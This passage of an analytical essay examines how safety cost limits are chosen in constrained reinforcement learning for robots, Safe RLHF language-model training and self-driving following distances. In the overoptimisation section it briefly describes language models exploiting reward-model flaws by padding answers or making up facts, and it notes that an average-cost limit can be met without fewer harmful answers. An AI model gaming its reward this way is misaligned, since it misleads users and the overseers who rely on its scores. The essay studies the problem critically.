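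The experiments with simulated robots are harder to interpret. A robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step on which it breaks its safety rule, and the limit on the average cost per step is 0.1 for Cartpole and Walker and 0.3 for Quadruped and Humanoid. The robots in the last two tasks may break their rules on up to 30 per cent of steps, three times the rate allowed in the other two. The task descriptions list these values without explaining them.

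Two further choices affect what the limits mean. The software offers several safety rules per task, and Lee and colleagues used only the one that was hardest for a robot learning by trial and error to satisfy. The software also has a setting from 0 to 1 that affects how often violations occur, which they set to 0.3 for Cartpole and Walker and 0.5 for the other tasks. A reader who sees only a limit of 0.1 can't tell how strict the rule was or that the researchers chose it for its difficulty.

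### The limit used in training

An algorithm can also train towards a different number from the limit its developers state. COptiDICE applies its limit to a deliberately high estimate of the cost, because estimates from recorded data contain errors and an underestimate would let an unsafe policy through. Raising the setting that controls how high the estimate is makes the policy more cautious, while the stated limit stays at 0.1.

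Li and colleagues tested a cruder version of the same precaution. PPO-BT, one of their comparison methods, tends to underestimate cost, so they also trained it on Goal with targets of 18, 15 and 10, below the true limit of 20. The lower targets reduced the actual cost, but PPO-BT balanced cost and return less well than their own method, which they say needs no "sensitive, task-specific threshold tuning".

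This tuning is a way of meeting a limit that somebody has already chosen, and a sensible precaution if the stated limit is the one that counts. But it complicates the claim that an outsider can check a limit. Someone who inspects the training settings might find a target of 15, while the safety documentation gives a limit of 20 and the measured cost differs from both. The outsider can tell whether the developers kept their word only by comparing the measured cost with the stated limit.

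### How the limits compare

| Experiments | Cost limit | Published reason | Performance seen first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, six robot tasks | 5, 20, 35 or 40 | Keeps the comparison informative at each level of difficulty | Not stated, but the reason concerns performance |
| Zhang and colleagues, speed tasks | Half the unconstrained speed | None for choosing half | Yes, the unconstrained speed |
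| Zhang and colleagues, circle tasks | 50 | None | Not stated |
| Lee and colleagues, random problems | 0.1 | None | Not stated, but the limit came before the data |
| Lee and colleagues, simulated robots | 0.1 or 0.3 | None | Not stated |

These three papers show that researchers set limits in these ways, but the sample is too small to show how common each way is. None of the published reasons for the limits refers to how much harm is acceptable.

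The piano benchmark OmniPiano has four limits, and the lower three are 3, 10 and 30 per cent of the highest. They form a scale of strictness, much like the three percentages in the FOCOPS appendix, so no single limit looks like a safety standard.

### What a benchmark limit is for

Researchers can fairly reply that this criticism misunderstands the limits, which are meant to help a benchmark tell good algorithms from bad ones. If a limit is so loose that every algorithm meets it easily, or so tight that none achieves anything, the experiment can't show which algorithms are better. Researchers need some knowledge of how the algorithms perform to choose a limit that separates them. The collisions are also simulated, so they hurt no one, and Li and colleagues never claim that 40 collisions would be acceptable in a real building.

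The FOCOPS results show how well a suitable limit can reveal differences between algorithms. On Humanoid, all four algorithms kept within the limit of 20.14, but their returns ranged from 471 for PPO-Lagrangian to 4,530 for FOCOPS. FOCOPS therefore performed far better on the task, whether or not 20.14 is a safe speed. For such comparisons, choosing the limit after a trial run is good experimental design, and demanding a justification based on harm would be a mistake.

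The reply also gives readers a way to judge the limits, by checking whether they separate the algorithms. Li and colleagues say that the uniform limit of 20 made the methods indistinguishable on Push and Button, and their figures for Push largely support this. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-BT and the paper's own method had returns between 3.20 and 4.77 at the fitted limit, and between 1.77 and 1.90 at the uniform one.

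On Button, by contrast, the returns of the same three methods were slightly closer together at the fitted limit of 40, where they lay between 8.73 and 9.01, than at the uniform limit of 20, where they lay between 1.78 and 2.62. Cost distinguished the methods at both limits. PPO-BT exceeded the limit by 27 per cent when it was 40 and by 29 per cent when it was 20, while the other two stayed within it both times, so the tighter limit was just as good at exposing the method that broke it. Robots trained under the looser limit pressed more buttons, but achieving that is a different aim from telling algorithms apart.

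Li and colleagues say in their abstract that their method aligns well with "true safety requirements". Here "true" means the limit built into the simulation, as opposed to the one the algorithm infers. Specialists will read it that way, but an outsider could easily conclude that somebody had established 35 collisions as the safety requirement for the Push task. The simulated judgements from which the method learns don't independently support that number, because the researchers generated them from the same limits.

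### Carrying the limit into deployment

The reply holds only while these limits stay in the benchmark. An engineer training a real robot needs to set a limit, and the published ones are at hand. Papers have already adopted the limit of 25 from earlier papers without giving a reason. If a warehouse used the Button limit for a robot with the same number of steps per episode, the robot could collide with something once every 25 steps and still comply.

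Difficulty and danger often have the same causes, such as crowding, moving obstacles and poor visibility, so a limit that rises with difficulty will often be loosest where an accident is most likely to hurt someone. Engineers who copy this procedure may not notice the problem, because fitting the limit to the difficulty of the task sounds reasonable. Suppose a warehouse robot works in a quiet aisle and a busy one. The busy aisle is harder to work in, so the procedure gives it the looser limit. A limit based on harm would be tighter there, because the robot has more people to hit.

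Benchmarks also leave out the option of not using the robot. Raising the limit until the robot becomes useful assumes that the robot will do the job. A researcher who includes the Button task wants a result for it, so a limit at which no robot presses any buttons looks like a flaw in the experiment. For a company, the same result can be the most useful one available. If the robot can do the job only by colliding with things 40 times, the company can wait for a better algorithm, clear the aisle or leave the work to people.

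A looser limit for a harder task can still be right. If human drivers already hit the shelves in the busy aisle 60 times a shift, a robot that hits them 40 times is an improvement, provided the collisions are no worse. But this argument requires measuring the harm that happens now. Measuring how much return the robot would lose under a tighter limit, or how often an unconstrained robot would hit the shelves, is no substitute.

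Engineers can still use the benchmark to choose an algorithm, but they should repeat the comparison at the limit they intend to apply, because the results can change with it. On Walker2d with a limit of 5, PPO-BT had an average cost of 4.91 and earned a higher return than Li and colleagues' own method. With a limit of 20, it again earned the higher return, but its average cost was 20.43, slightly over the limit. Both averages are so close to their limits that the differences could be due to chance. Even so, an engineer who saw only the results for the limit of 5 would have approved PPO-BT, despite its failure to meet the limit of 20.

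## Limits on harmful answers in language-model training

Software can count how often a simulated robot hits a vase, but it can count a language model's harmful answers only after somebody has decided what makes an answer harmful. Researchers who want to limit that harm therefore have to define a measure of it as well as choose the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did both in *Safe RLHF*, and many later papers build on their method.

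The method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adapting a language model to people's preferences. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each answer is one episode, and the reward model scores it once it is complete.

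### Separate judgements of help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, the person comparing answers gives one overall preference, which can force a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised reply is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The person comparing them weighs helpfulness against harm privately, and the data include only the resulting preference.

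Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately. The annotators first labelled each answer harmless if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and harmful otherwise. They then ranked the answers to each prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on harm, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

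The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm rankings and labels trained a cost model. The cost model gives each answer y a number C(y), and the rankings teach it through this formula:

probability that y is more harmful than z = σ(C(y) − C(z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fit to the rankings depends only on the difference between the two costs. Adding 10 to every cost wouldn't change the fit, so rankings alone can't be used to tell which costs are acceptable.

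The labels fix the zero point. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the boundary between harmful and harmless and give it a cost of 0. The probability that y is more harmful than this boundary answer is then σ(C(y)). Training pushes the cost above 0 for answers that annotators labelled harmful and below 0 for those they labelled harmless. For a pair in which y is the more harmful answer, the cost model minimises

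−log σ(C(y) − C(z)) − log σ(s_y × C(y)) − log σ(s_z × C(z))

where s is +1 for a harmful label and −1 for a harmless one. As a rough guide, a cost of 0 means that the model finds either label equally likely, and a cost of −3 means about a 5 per cent chance of a harmful label. The rankings also shape the scores, so these percentages are only approximate.

### The limit in each round

Dai and colleagues first aim to maximise expected reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below 0. They explain that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limit the average cost instead. The average cost plus a setting d must be at most 0, which makes the cost limit −d. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit during training.

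"Safe RLHF" describes three rounds of training that started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. A table in its appendix lists the cost limits alongside learning rates and batch sizes.

| Round | Resulting model | Limit on average cost | Cost model's accuracy on harmful and harmless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beaver-v1 | 0 | 95.6% |
| 2 | Beaver-v2 | −3 | 84.5% |
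| 3 | Beaver-v3 | −3 | 85.9% |

The paper gives no reason for either value or for the change. The first limit may have stopped constraining the model. Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts fell almost evenly on either side of 0, and after the first round they shifted towards lower cost, so a limit of 0 might have had little effect in the second round. Or Dai and colleagues may have wanted a margin for error, since the later cost models misclassified about one answer in seven. Either would be a sensible reason to tighten the limit.

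Even the two limits of −3 were not exactly equivalent. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, so the scale could shift. They also changed the mix of prompts, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The average depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a model that answers mostly cooking questions can meet a limit that it would miss on questions about weapons.

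### What an average permits

Suppose that every harmless answer has a cost of −6 and every harmful one a cost of 4. If the limit on the average cost is −3, up to 30 per cent of the answers can be harmful, because 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × 4 = −3. If further training lowers the cost of the harmless answers to −10, the permitted share rises to 50 per cent. Training could lower the cost in this way by making the model's refusals more emphatic, without reducing the number of harmful answers.

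This problem is milder for limits on collisions, because a robot's cost cannot fall below 0, so a perfect episode can offset only a limited excess elsewhere. In Safe RLHF, costs can be negative, so an especially harmless answer can offset a harmful one in the average. Dai and colleagues introduce d to control the probability of harmful answers, but a limit on the average score controls that probability only loosely.

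*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

### What the training achieved in 2023

Annotators labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons of the models' answers. When people judged the answers, Beaver-v3's rating was higher than Alpaca's by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. When the language model GPT-4 judged them, the differences were 245 and 268.

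These results showed that a small model of that period could become both more helpful and less harmful. They don't show how much the limit of −3 contributed, because the researchers also collected new prompts and judgements between rounds. The paper compares Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one aim but made the other worse, and weights of 1 and 2 brought smaller improvements than Safe RLHF did. The paper doesn't compare different limits in this way, so readers can't see how much less helpful the model would have been with a limit of −4, or how much more helpful with a limit of −2.

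### Who set the limit

Dai and colleagues chose the values 0 and −3, but their meaning depends on the labelling guidelines, which determine whether an answer falls above or below 0. The 14 categories came from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset by a team that included several of the same researchers. One category covers controversial topics and politics. The label gives a risk in that category the same sign as a risk of child abuse, so only the harm rankings can separate the two by severity.

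If the guidelines dropped the political category, annotators would mark more political answers as harmless, and a retrained cost model would give those answers lower costs. The language model could then discuss politics more freely, or write more harmful answers of other kinds, while the published limit stayed at −3. The argument that anyone can see when a developer relaxes a limit therefore holds only if the developer also publishes changes to the guidelines.

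The annotators had some influence, since they agreed with one another on safety only about two-thirds of the time and somebody's judgement had to prevail in the rest. But the researchers controlled who did the work and which labels they accepted. A data firm recruited about 200 candidates and kept 70, who had to match at least 90 per cent of an answer key written by the researchers. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of the labels in each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of those labels.

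The paper gives reasons for this second 90 per cent but none for the limit of −3. According to the paper, full agreement would be unrealistic and too expensive, and insisting on it could add the researchers' own biases to the data. A reader can dispute those reasons, for example by arguing that labels about child abuse deserve a stricter check.

The researchers therefore controlled almost every aspect of the limit. They chose the number, adopted the definition of harm and decided whether the annotators had applied it correctly. The public and the model's future users had no part in the process the paper describes.

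### Whether the threshold was external

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues chose the limit as one of the model's training settings and changed it after the first round. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints over fixed penalties, cite the paper when they write of "externally specified thresholds such as acceptable safety levels". This description is accurate in the narrow sense that the training algorithm takes the limit as given. Dai and colleagues' own term, "predefined", fits better, because "externally specified" suggests a requirement from a regulator or a client, and the paper mentions neither.

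Safe RLHF also does not fit the "non-negotiable requirements" that Ramirez and colleagues have in mind. They warn that a model trained with a fixed penalty may give a few unsafe answers in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even when it is required to give none. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost allows the same exchange. Dai and colleagues' first formulation required every answer to be harmless, but they dropped that requirement because it was too hard to enforce.

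The case still supports part of the argument for stated limits. The appendix shows that the limit went from 0 to −3, and Dai and colleagues released their data and code, so another team can repeat the training and test the result. Someone with only the paper, though, can't tell what an average cost of −3 means for users. The 2.45 per cent rate of harmful answers is much easier to understand, but it was a measured result that nobody had set as a limit.

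### Limits taken from the peak of an evaluation

In the same month, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) also used constraints in RLHF, but for a different purpose. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, they tried to stop a language model from exploiting flaws in its reward model, which only approximates what people want. Higher-scoring answers are better up to some point, but beyond it a model may gain points by padding its answers or making up facts to sound expert. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues call the score at which it begins the "proxy point" and use that score as the limit.

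The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two scores to compare its replies with what a person had said next. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score records whether the reply does the same kind of thing as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information.

To judge the replies independently, they averaged six other automatic measures, three of text quality and three of variety. They then trained models to maximise either METEOR or intent alone, with five runs for each, and tracked this average during training. In both cases it rose at first and then fell.

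Training that raises one score also affects the other, so the two separate peaks do not give the best pair of limits. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a curved surface to the data from all ten runs, with the two scores as horizontal axes and the evaluation as height. They ignored regions with too little data and took the highest remaining point, which gave limits of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These limits worked better than the separate peaks.

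In the most successful version, the language model had to reach a target on both scores while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. It achieved a higher evaluation score than a model trained on a fixed mixture of the two scores, even though the researchers had also tuned the mixture over ten runs. A version that treated the targets as ceilings and otherwise maximised the scores as usual did less well, probably because its training was less stable.

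They also tested different limits. With both targets 10 per cent lower, the evaluation score improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With both 10 per cent higher, training pushed the two scores past the point where they were useful, and the evaluation score got worse.

### Why performance may set this limit

These limits are deliberately based on performance, which is reasonable for this purpose. A METEOR score matters only as a sign of good conversation, so there is no reason to keep raising it once the conversation stops improving. The evaluation curve is flat at its peak, so a slightly higher or lower limit makes almost no difference. Setting the limit there hides no sacrifice, because no performance is given up. A limit on harm, by contrast, usually stops the system while its return is still rising, so someone gives up performance to protect someone else.

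The published reason also implies that moving the limit in either direction will make the replies worse, and Moskovitz and colleagues tested this. Their limit marks a real saturation point like the one Ray and colleagues claimed for safety requirements, except that an experiment can locate it.

But the procedure depends on the quality of the evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose their six measures to produce the rise and fall they wanted to study, not to model human preferences. The limits of 0.23 and 0.48 therefore demonstrate the method, but they don't show how closely a chatbot should imitate human conversation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a learned reward model and used a second, "gold" model to locate the proxy point, so errors in the gold model carry over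 into the limit.

Finding the limit also takes a lot of computation, so Moskovitz and colleagues developed a version that searches for it within a single, longer training run. Whenever the model reaches a pair of targets, the program measures the evaluation score and uses it to choose the next pair. People choose only the evaluation measure, and the software sets the limit.

The same procedure would be a poor way to limit harm to people. Suppose a company plotted user ratings against the share of harmful answers and set its limit where ratings were highest. Some users would give high ratings to a model that helped them harass a neighbour, but the neighbour would not be rating it. The limit would be precise and repeatable, but it would not account for harm to the neighbour, whom it was supposed to protect.

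### Limits in 2025 and 2026

Later papers often describe the limit without making clear who should choose it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls the limit in Safe RLHF "a predefined safety threshold", and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "user-specified". The "user" here is whoever runs the training, since people using the chatbot can't set the limit.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* trains a very small language model with a cost model that Dai and colleagues released in 2023. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on the judgements from all three of their rounds and used it only to evaluate their models. It correctly classified 85.8 per cent of test answers as harmful or harmless. Anyone who trains with this cost model, whatever limit they set, also adopts the 14 categories and the annotators' reading of them.

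*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets the limit at 0 "for simplicity". This is a fair convention in a mathematical paper, because subtracting the limit from every cost turns any limit into 0. But the subtraction also hides the original choice of limit. A team that wanted to permit an average cost of 2 could subtract 2 from every cost and truthfully report a limit of 0.

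*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports results more favourable to stated limits. It compares models that handle both images and text, trained with harm budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and a looser value. The models refused 40.9 per cent of harmful requests under the loosest budget, 51.3 per cent at 0.10 and 53.9 per cent at 0.05. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 2 and 4 per cent, and accuracy on a general test was no lower than before training.

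Setting a budget also found the penalty weight automatically, as advocates of constraints promise. With the budget of 0.10, the multiplier rose to 2.0 and then settled near 1.4. Training again with the weight fixed at 2 reduced harm on new test cases to 8.1 per cent, about the same as in the constrained run. With the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value, harm was 12.0 per cent, no better than with no budget.

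*Safety as a Budget* calls the budget a "control knob", and testing three settings is a good way to check whether it works, but it does not establish that 0.05 or 0.10 is an acceptable amount of harm. The results even suggest a case for going lower, since the tighter budgets caused almost no measured loss of usefulness. One practical obstacle is that at 0.05 the multiplier was still rising when training ended, so training was still pushing the model to meet that budget.

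Changing the limit may soon require no training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and control which answers it gives. In the simplest version, the model writes several candidate answers and the software picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. To find λ, the software scores sample answers to a small set of prompts and searches for the value that brings the estimated average cost to the limit. The search is quick because increasing λ never raises that average.

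An operator could use this method to tighten a limit as soon as a problem appeared, or to try ten limits in an afternoon and keep the one users liked best. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the calibration may be unreliable if its prompts differ from those the system later receives. If the calibration prompts include too few dangerous requests, the chosen λ will be too low for the requests the system actually receives, and the average cost will exceed the stated limit.

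## The safe following distance of automated cars

The gap between an automated car and the car in front is easier for an outsider to judge than a language model's average cost of −3, which means little to someone outside the field. The gap is in metres, and anyone with a roadside camera can measure it. Governments also write rules about such gaps in public. Following distance is therefore a favourable case for the view that stated limits make trade-offs visible.

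*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes an influential method for setting the gap, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The planner, the software that decides how the car moves, may optimise for speed, comfort or any other goal while the gap is at least a computed minimum. Once the gap is shorter than that, the car may still accelerate for a short reaction time, at up to a set maximum rate. It must then brake at a set rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

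### The formula and its constants

For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the formula is:

minimum gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's reaction time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during its reaction time
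- b_rear: the lowest rate at which the rear car will then brake
- b_front: the highest rate at which the front car will brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops, which reduces the gap needed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_front. Within those assumptions the permitted number of collisions is zero, but choosing the constants still involves a trade-off.

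Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is 1 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². If engineers assume that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the minimum gap is

30 + 1 + 32²/8 − 30²/16 = 102.75, or about 103 m.

If they assume 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls from 128 to about 85 and the gap to about 60 m.

If cars are 5 m long and all keep exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour with a 103 m gap and 1,660 with a 60 m gap. The shadow price, which here is the extra flow from shortening the gap by one metre, is about 9 cars an hour at 103 m and about 26 at 60 m.

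The same car may brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road but only 4 m/s² on a wet one, so choosing between the two values means deciding which roads and brakes the following distance should allow for.

### Who should set the constants

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the trade-off openly. They want their rules to fit the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They also want the rules to produce "useful" driving, because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. For example, they consider a rule that lets a car change lanes only when nobody else has to adjust too cautious for most societies.

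Similarly, a higher b_front covers more of what real drivers do but lengthens the gap. If b_front is infinite, the automated car has to treat the car in front as stationary. In the example with b_rear at 4 m/s², the gap would then be 159 m and the lane would carry about 660 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the constants because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

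The constants also determine who is at fault in a collision, which is another reason not to let manufacturers choose them. Under RSS, a car is responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly to a dangerous gap. If the front car brakes harder than b_front, a rear car that has followed every rule isn't at fault under the model. A manufacturer that set its own b_front would therefore be choosing which collisions it would be responsible for.

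Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also accept constants that differ between road conditions, and between robots and human drivers, since a computer usually reacts faster. Cutting the reaction time from 1 s to 0.3 s shortens the 103 m gap to 70 m. The faster reaction therefore increases traffic flow, just as the warehouse team with a true cost limit used its better robot to handle more parcels.

### Values that make driving possible

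Engineers who wanted to use RSS needed values for its constants before regulators set them. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, describes the constants as undefined and open to regulation, then suggests starting values. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, repeats another set from earlier research. In both sets, the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less, but the resulting gaps at 30 m/s are very different.

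| Constants | Reaction time | Acceleration | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 70 m | 1,440 |
| Worked example above | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 103 m | 1,000 |
| Intel's suggestion | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 116 m | 890 |

Intel takes the two braking rates from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. In its documentation, Intel admits that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and questions whether assuming less is tolerable. But it warns that if the assumed rates for the two cars are too far apart, an automated car will drive too defensively to take part in dense traffic.

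It then compares the formula with the common practice among German drivers of leaving a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, which is 25 m at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 2 s, the formula requires about 40 m at that speed if the car does not accelerate while reacting, and about 80 m if it accelerates at 4 m/s². Intel concludes that the constants may need adjusting "to allow reasonable driving".

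This reasoning is clearest in the sideways constants. Intel starts from a lane 3 m wide and a car 2 m wide, which leaves half a metre on each side. Cars in neighbouring lanes must be able to pass each other without triggering a response, so the distance a car might drift sideways must fit within that half-metre. Intel therefore suggests a maximum sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s². Over a reaction time of 2 s, the car drifts 0.4 m, and it needs another 0.1 m to stop drifting, which uses exactly the half-metre available. Intel acknowledges that cars can swerve much harder. The constant describes what other drivers would have to do for overtaking to remain possible.

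An engineer could choose constants to fit a desired following distance in the same way. At 108 km/h, the German custom gives a gap of 54 m, and the worked example produces that gap if b_rear is about 6.5 m/s². The documentation would then list plausible physical constants, and a reader could not tell that the engineer had started from the gap.

Researchers have also fitted the constants to records of real traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), a paper on planning a car's movements, cites an analysis of car-following on German highways and a calibration based on recordings of everyday driving. Researchers can use such data to correct mistaken assumptions about how hard people brake, but not to determine how much risk is acceptable. The data includes drivers who follow too closely, and constants fitted to their behaviour would reflect their tolerance for risk.

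A single set of constants also has to work in very different conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe gap is far longer on an icy hill than on a flat, dry road, and warns that using a worst-case gap in all conditions is unlikely to produce a car that people want to use. If the worked example allowed for ice by assuming that the rear car brakes at only 1 m/s², the gap would be about 490 m, even on a dry day.

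### An industry standard without values

The engineering association IEEE addressed the question in IEEE 2846, a standard on what an automated car may assume about other road users. The standard's working group included carmakers, chip designers, universities and governments. Its chair, Jack Weast of Intel, said in an interview for Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group had to give up on perfect safety, because requiring it would limit cars to 5 miles an hour or keep them off the road.

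The standard lists the assumptions a developer must consider but does not fix their values. For following another vehicle, IEEE's overview of the final draft (2022) gives an upper bound on how hard that vehicle is assumed to brake, but the bound is a symbol with no number. IEEE calls the standard a "framework for acceptable risk", but the accepted level of risk depends on the numbers someone chooses for the symbols. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find those numbers.

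The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour covers behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but it sets no minimum for that rate. Braking at 12 m/s² could qualify, although Intel's starting values exclude it. In the 30 technical documents the working group reviewed, maximum pedestrian speeds ranged from 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for running at an intersection, which is roughly the top speed of a world-class sprinter. A car that allowed for a pedestrian running that fast at every kerb would have to drive very slowly through town.

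A standard without values makes sense because vehicles, roads and driving habits differ between countries. It also gives regulators a common list of questions to ask manufacturers. But two companies can both follow the standard and keep very different following distances, so the public can't tell from compliance which trade-off either company has made.

### The numbers in United Nations rules

Governments have set some values themselves. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front at speeds up to 60 km/h. For cars and light vans, the minimum rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, and for buses and lorries from 1.2 s to 2.4 s.

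A car at 60 km/h therefore has to stay at least 26.7 m behind the car in front. RSS with Intel's constants would require about 52 m. The shorter gap may still be enough, because the regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a car that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the automated car can hold its speed for one second and still stop in time by braking at 5.8 m/s². RSS requires a longer gap because Intel's constants assume that the automated car brakes less hard and may accelerate before it brakes.

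The rule for cars that cut in shows which collisions the regulation excuses. If an automated car is closing on a slower one that moves into its lane, it must avoid a collision when the time to impact is more than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. If the other car cuts in 13 m ahead, the system has to avoid a collision. If it cuts in 10 m ahead, the regulation requires only that the system try to reduce the risk. Increasing the assumed braking rate from 6 to 8 m/s² would shorten the threshold to 9.8 m, so the system would have to avoid a collision in the 10 m case too.

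The general standard behind these numbers is a "competent and careful" human driver. An annex describes such drivers with mathematical models, which assessors can put through the same simulated emergencies as the automated car. Whether a collision counts as preventable therefore depends partly on the model driver's reaction time and braking.

The regulation also sets different limits for different circumstances. During an ordinary lane change, the car should not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake at more than 3.0 m/s². If the human driver has failed to take over and the car is moving to a safer place to stop, the limit rises to 3.7 m/s². Because both limits are stated, anyone can see how much more braking the car may impose on others in an emergency, and can argue that it is too much.

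The negotiating record is also public. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an index of the drafting documents, includes a July 2019 Korean paper on minimum following distance. It also lists industry associations' comments on proposed braking thresholds and a Japanese proposal on cut-ins, both from January 2020. A critic can therefore find out who asked for what, which was impossible with the limits of 25 and −3.

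When negotiators raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h, they did not extend the table of time gaps. Above 60 km/h, where collisions do the most damage, the law of the country where the car is driving sets the minimum distance. According to IEEE's overview, German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that value in the worked example would lengthen the 103 m gap to 114 m and the 60 m gap to 71 m.

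### The collisions that the constants allow

The assumptions behind the safe following distance are easy to dispute because they are stated in physical units. An engineer who doubts that cars brake at no more than 8 m/s² can measure a car's braking on a track and publish the result.

But the formula contains no term for how often a front car brakes harder than b_front, or for what happens when it does. In the worked example, with its 60 m gap, the front car might brake at 12 m/s², the highest rate Intel mentions. If the rear car accelerates during its reaction time, as the rules permit, and then brakes at exactly 6 m/s², it hits the front car at 54 km/h. If it holds its speed during the reaction time instead, it hits at 34 km/h. A passenger could not work out from the published constants whether to expect such a collision once in a thousand journeys or once in a billion.

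Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state an acceptable risk elsewhere in their paper. They estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and suggest that society would accept one per billion hours from automated cars. They base the second figure on airbags and aviation standards, and compare it with the chance that a wing falls off an aircraft in flight. A citizen can understand and contest this figure much more easily than a braking constant.

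"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" shows why a target of one death per billion hours is almost impossible to check by driving. The test would take around 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. This is a large part of the paper's case for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose rules can be verified by mathematical proof. The proof establishes that the car obeys the constants in those rules, but linking the constants to a death rate would take evidence about how real drivers brake.

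### Britain's choice of words over numbers

The British government considered a numerical target for safety outcomes and decided against one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, proposes ten. For example, the vehicle should respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather and "maintain safe margins". None of them includes a following distance, a reaction time or a braking rate.

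The Act calls for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. The government proposes "equivalent", arguing that a higher standard has no agreed definition and could go beyond international rules, which would delay deployment and the safety benefits it expects. The effect on deployment therefore influenced the choice, much as the number of parcels influenced the warehouse's limit, but here the government published its reason and asked the public to respond to it.

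One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in public workshops suggested a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replied that early deployments would be too small to produce statistically significant results, that collision rates vary between types of road, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are strong objections to using such a target to authorise vehicles, but weaker ones to publishing it as an aim for the whole fleet, which ministers will have to assess every year anyway.

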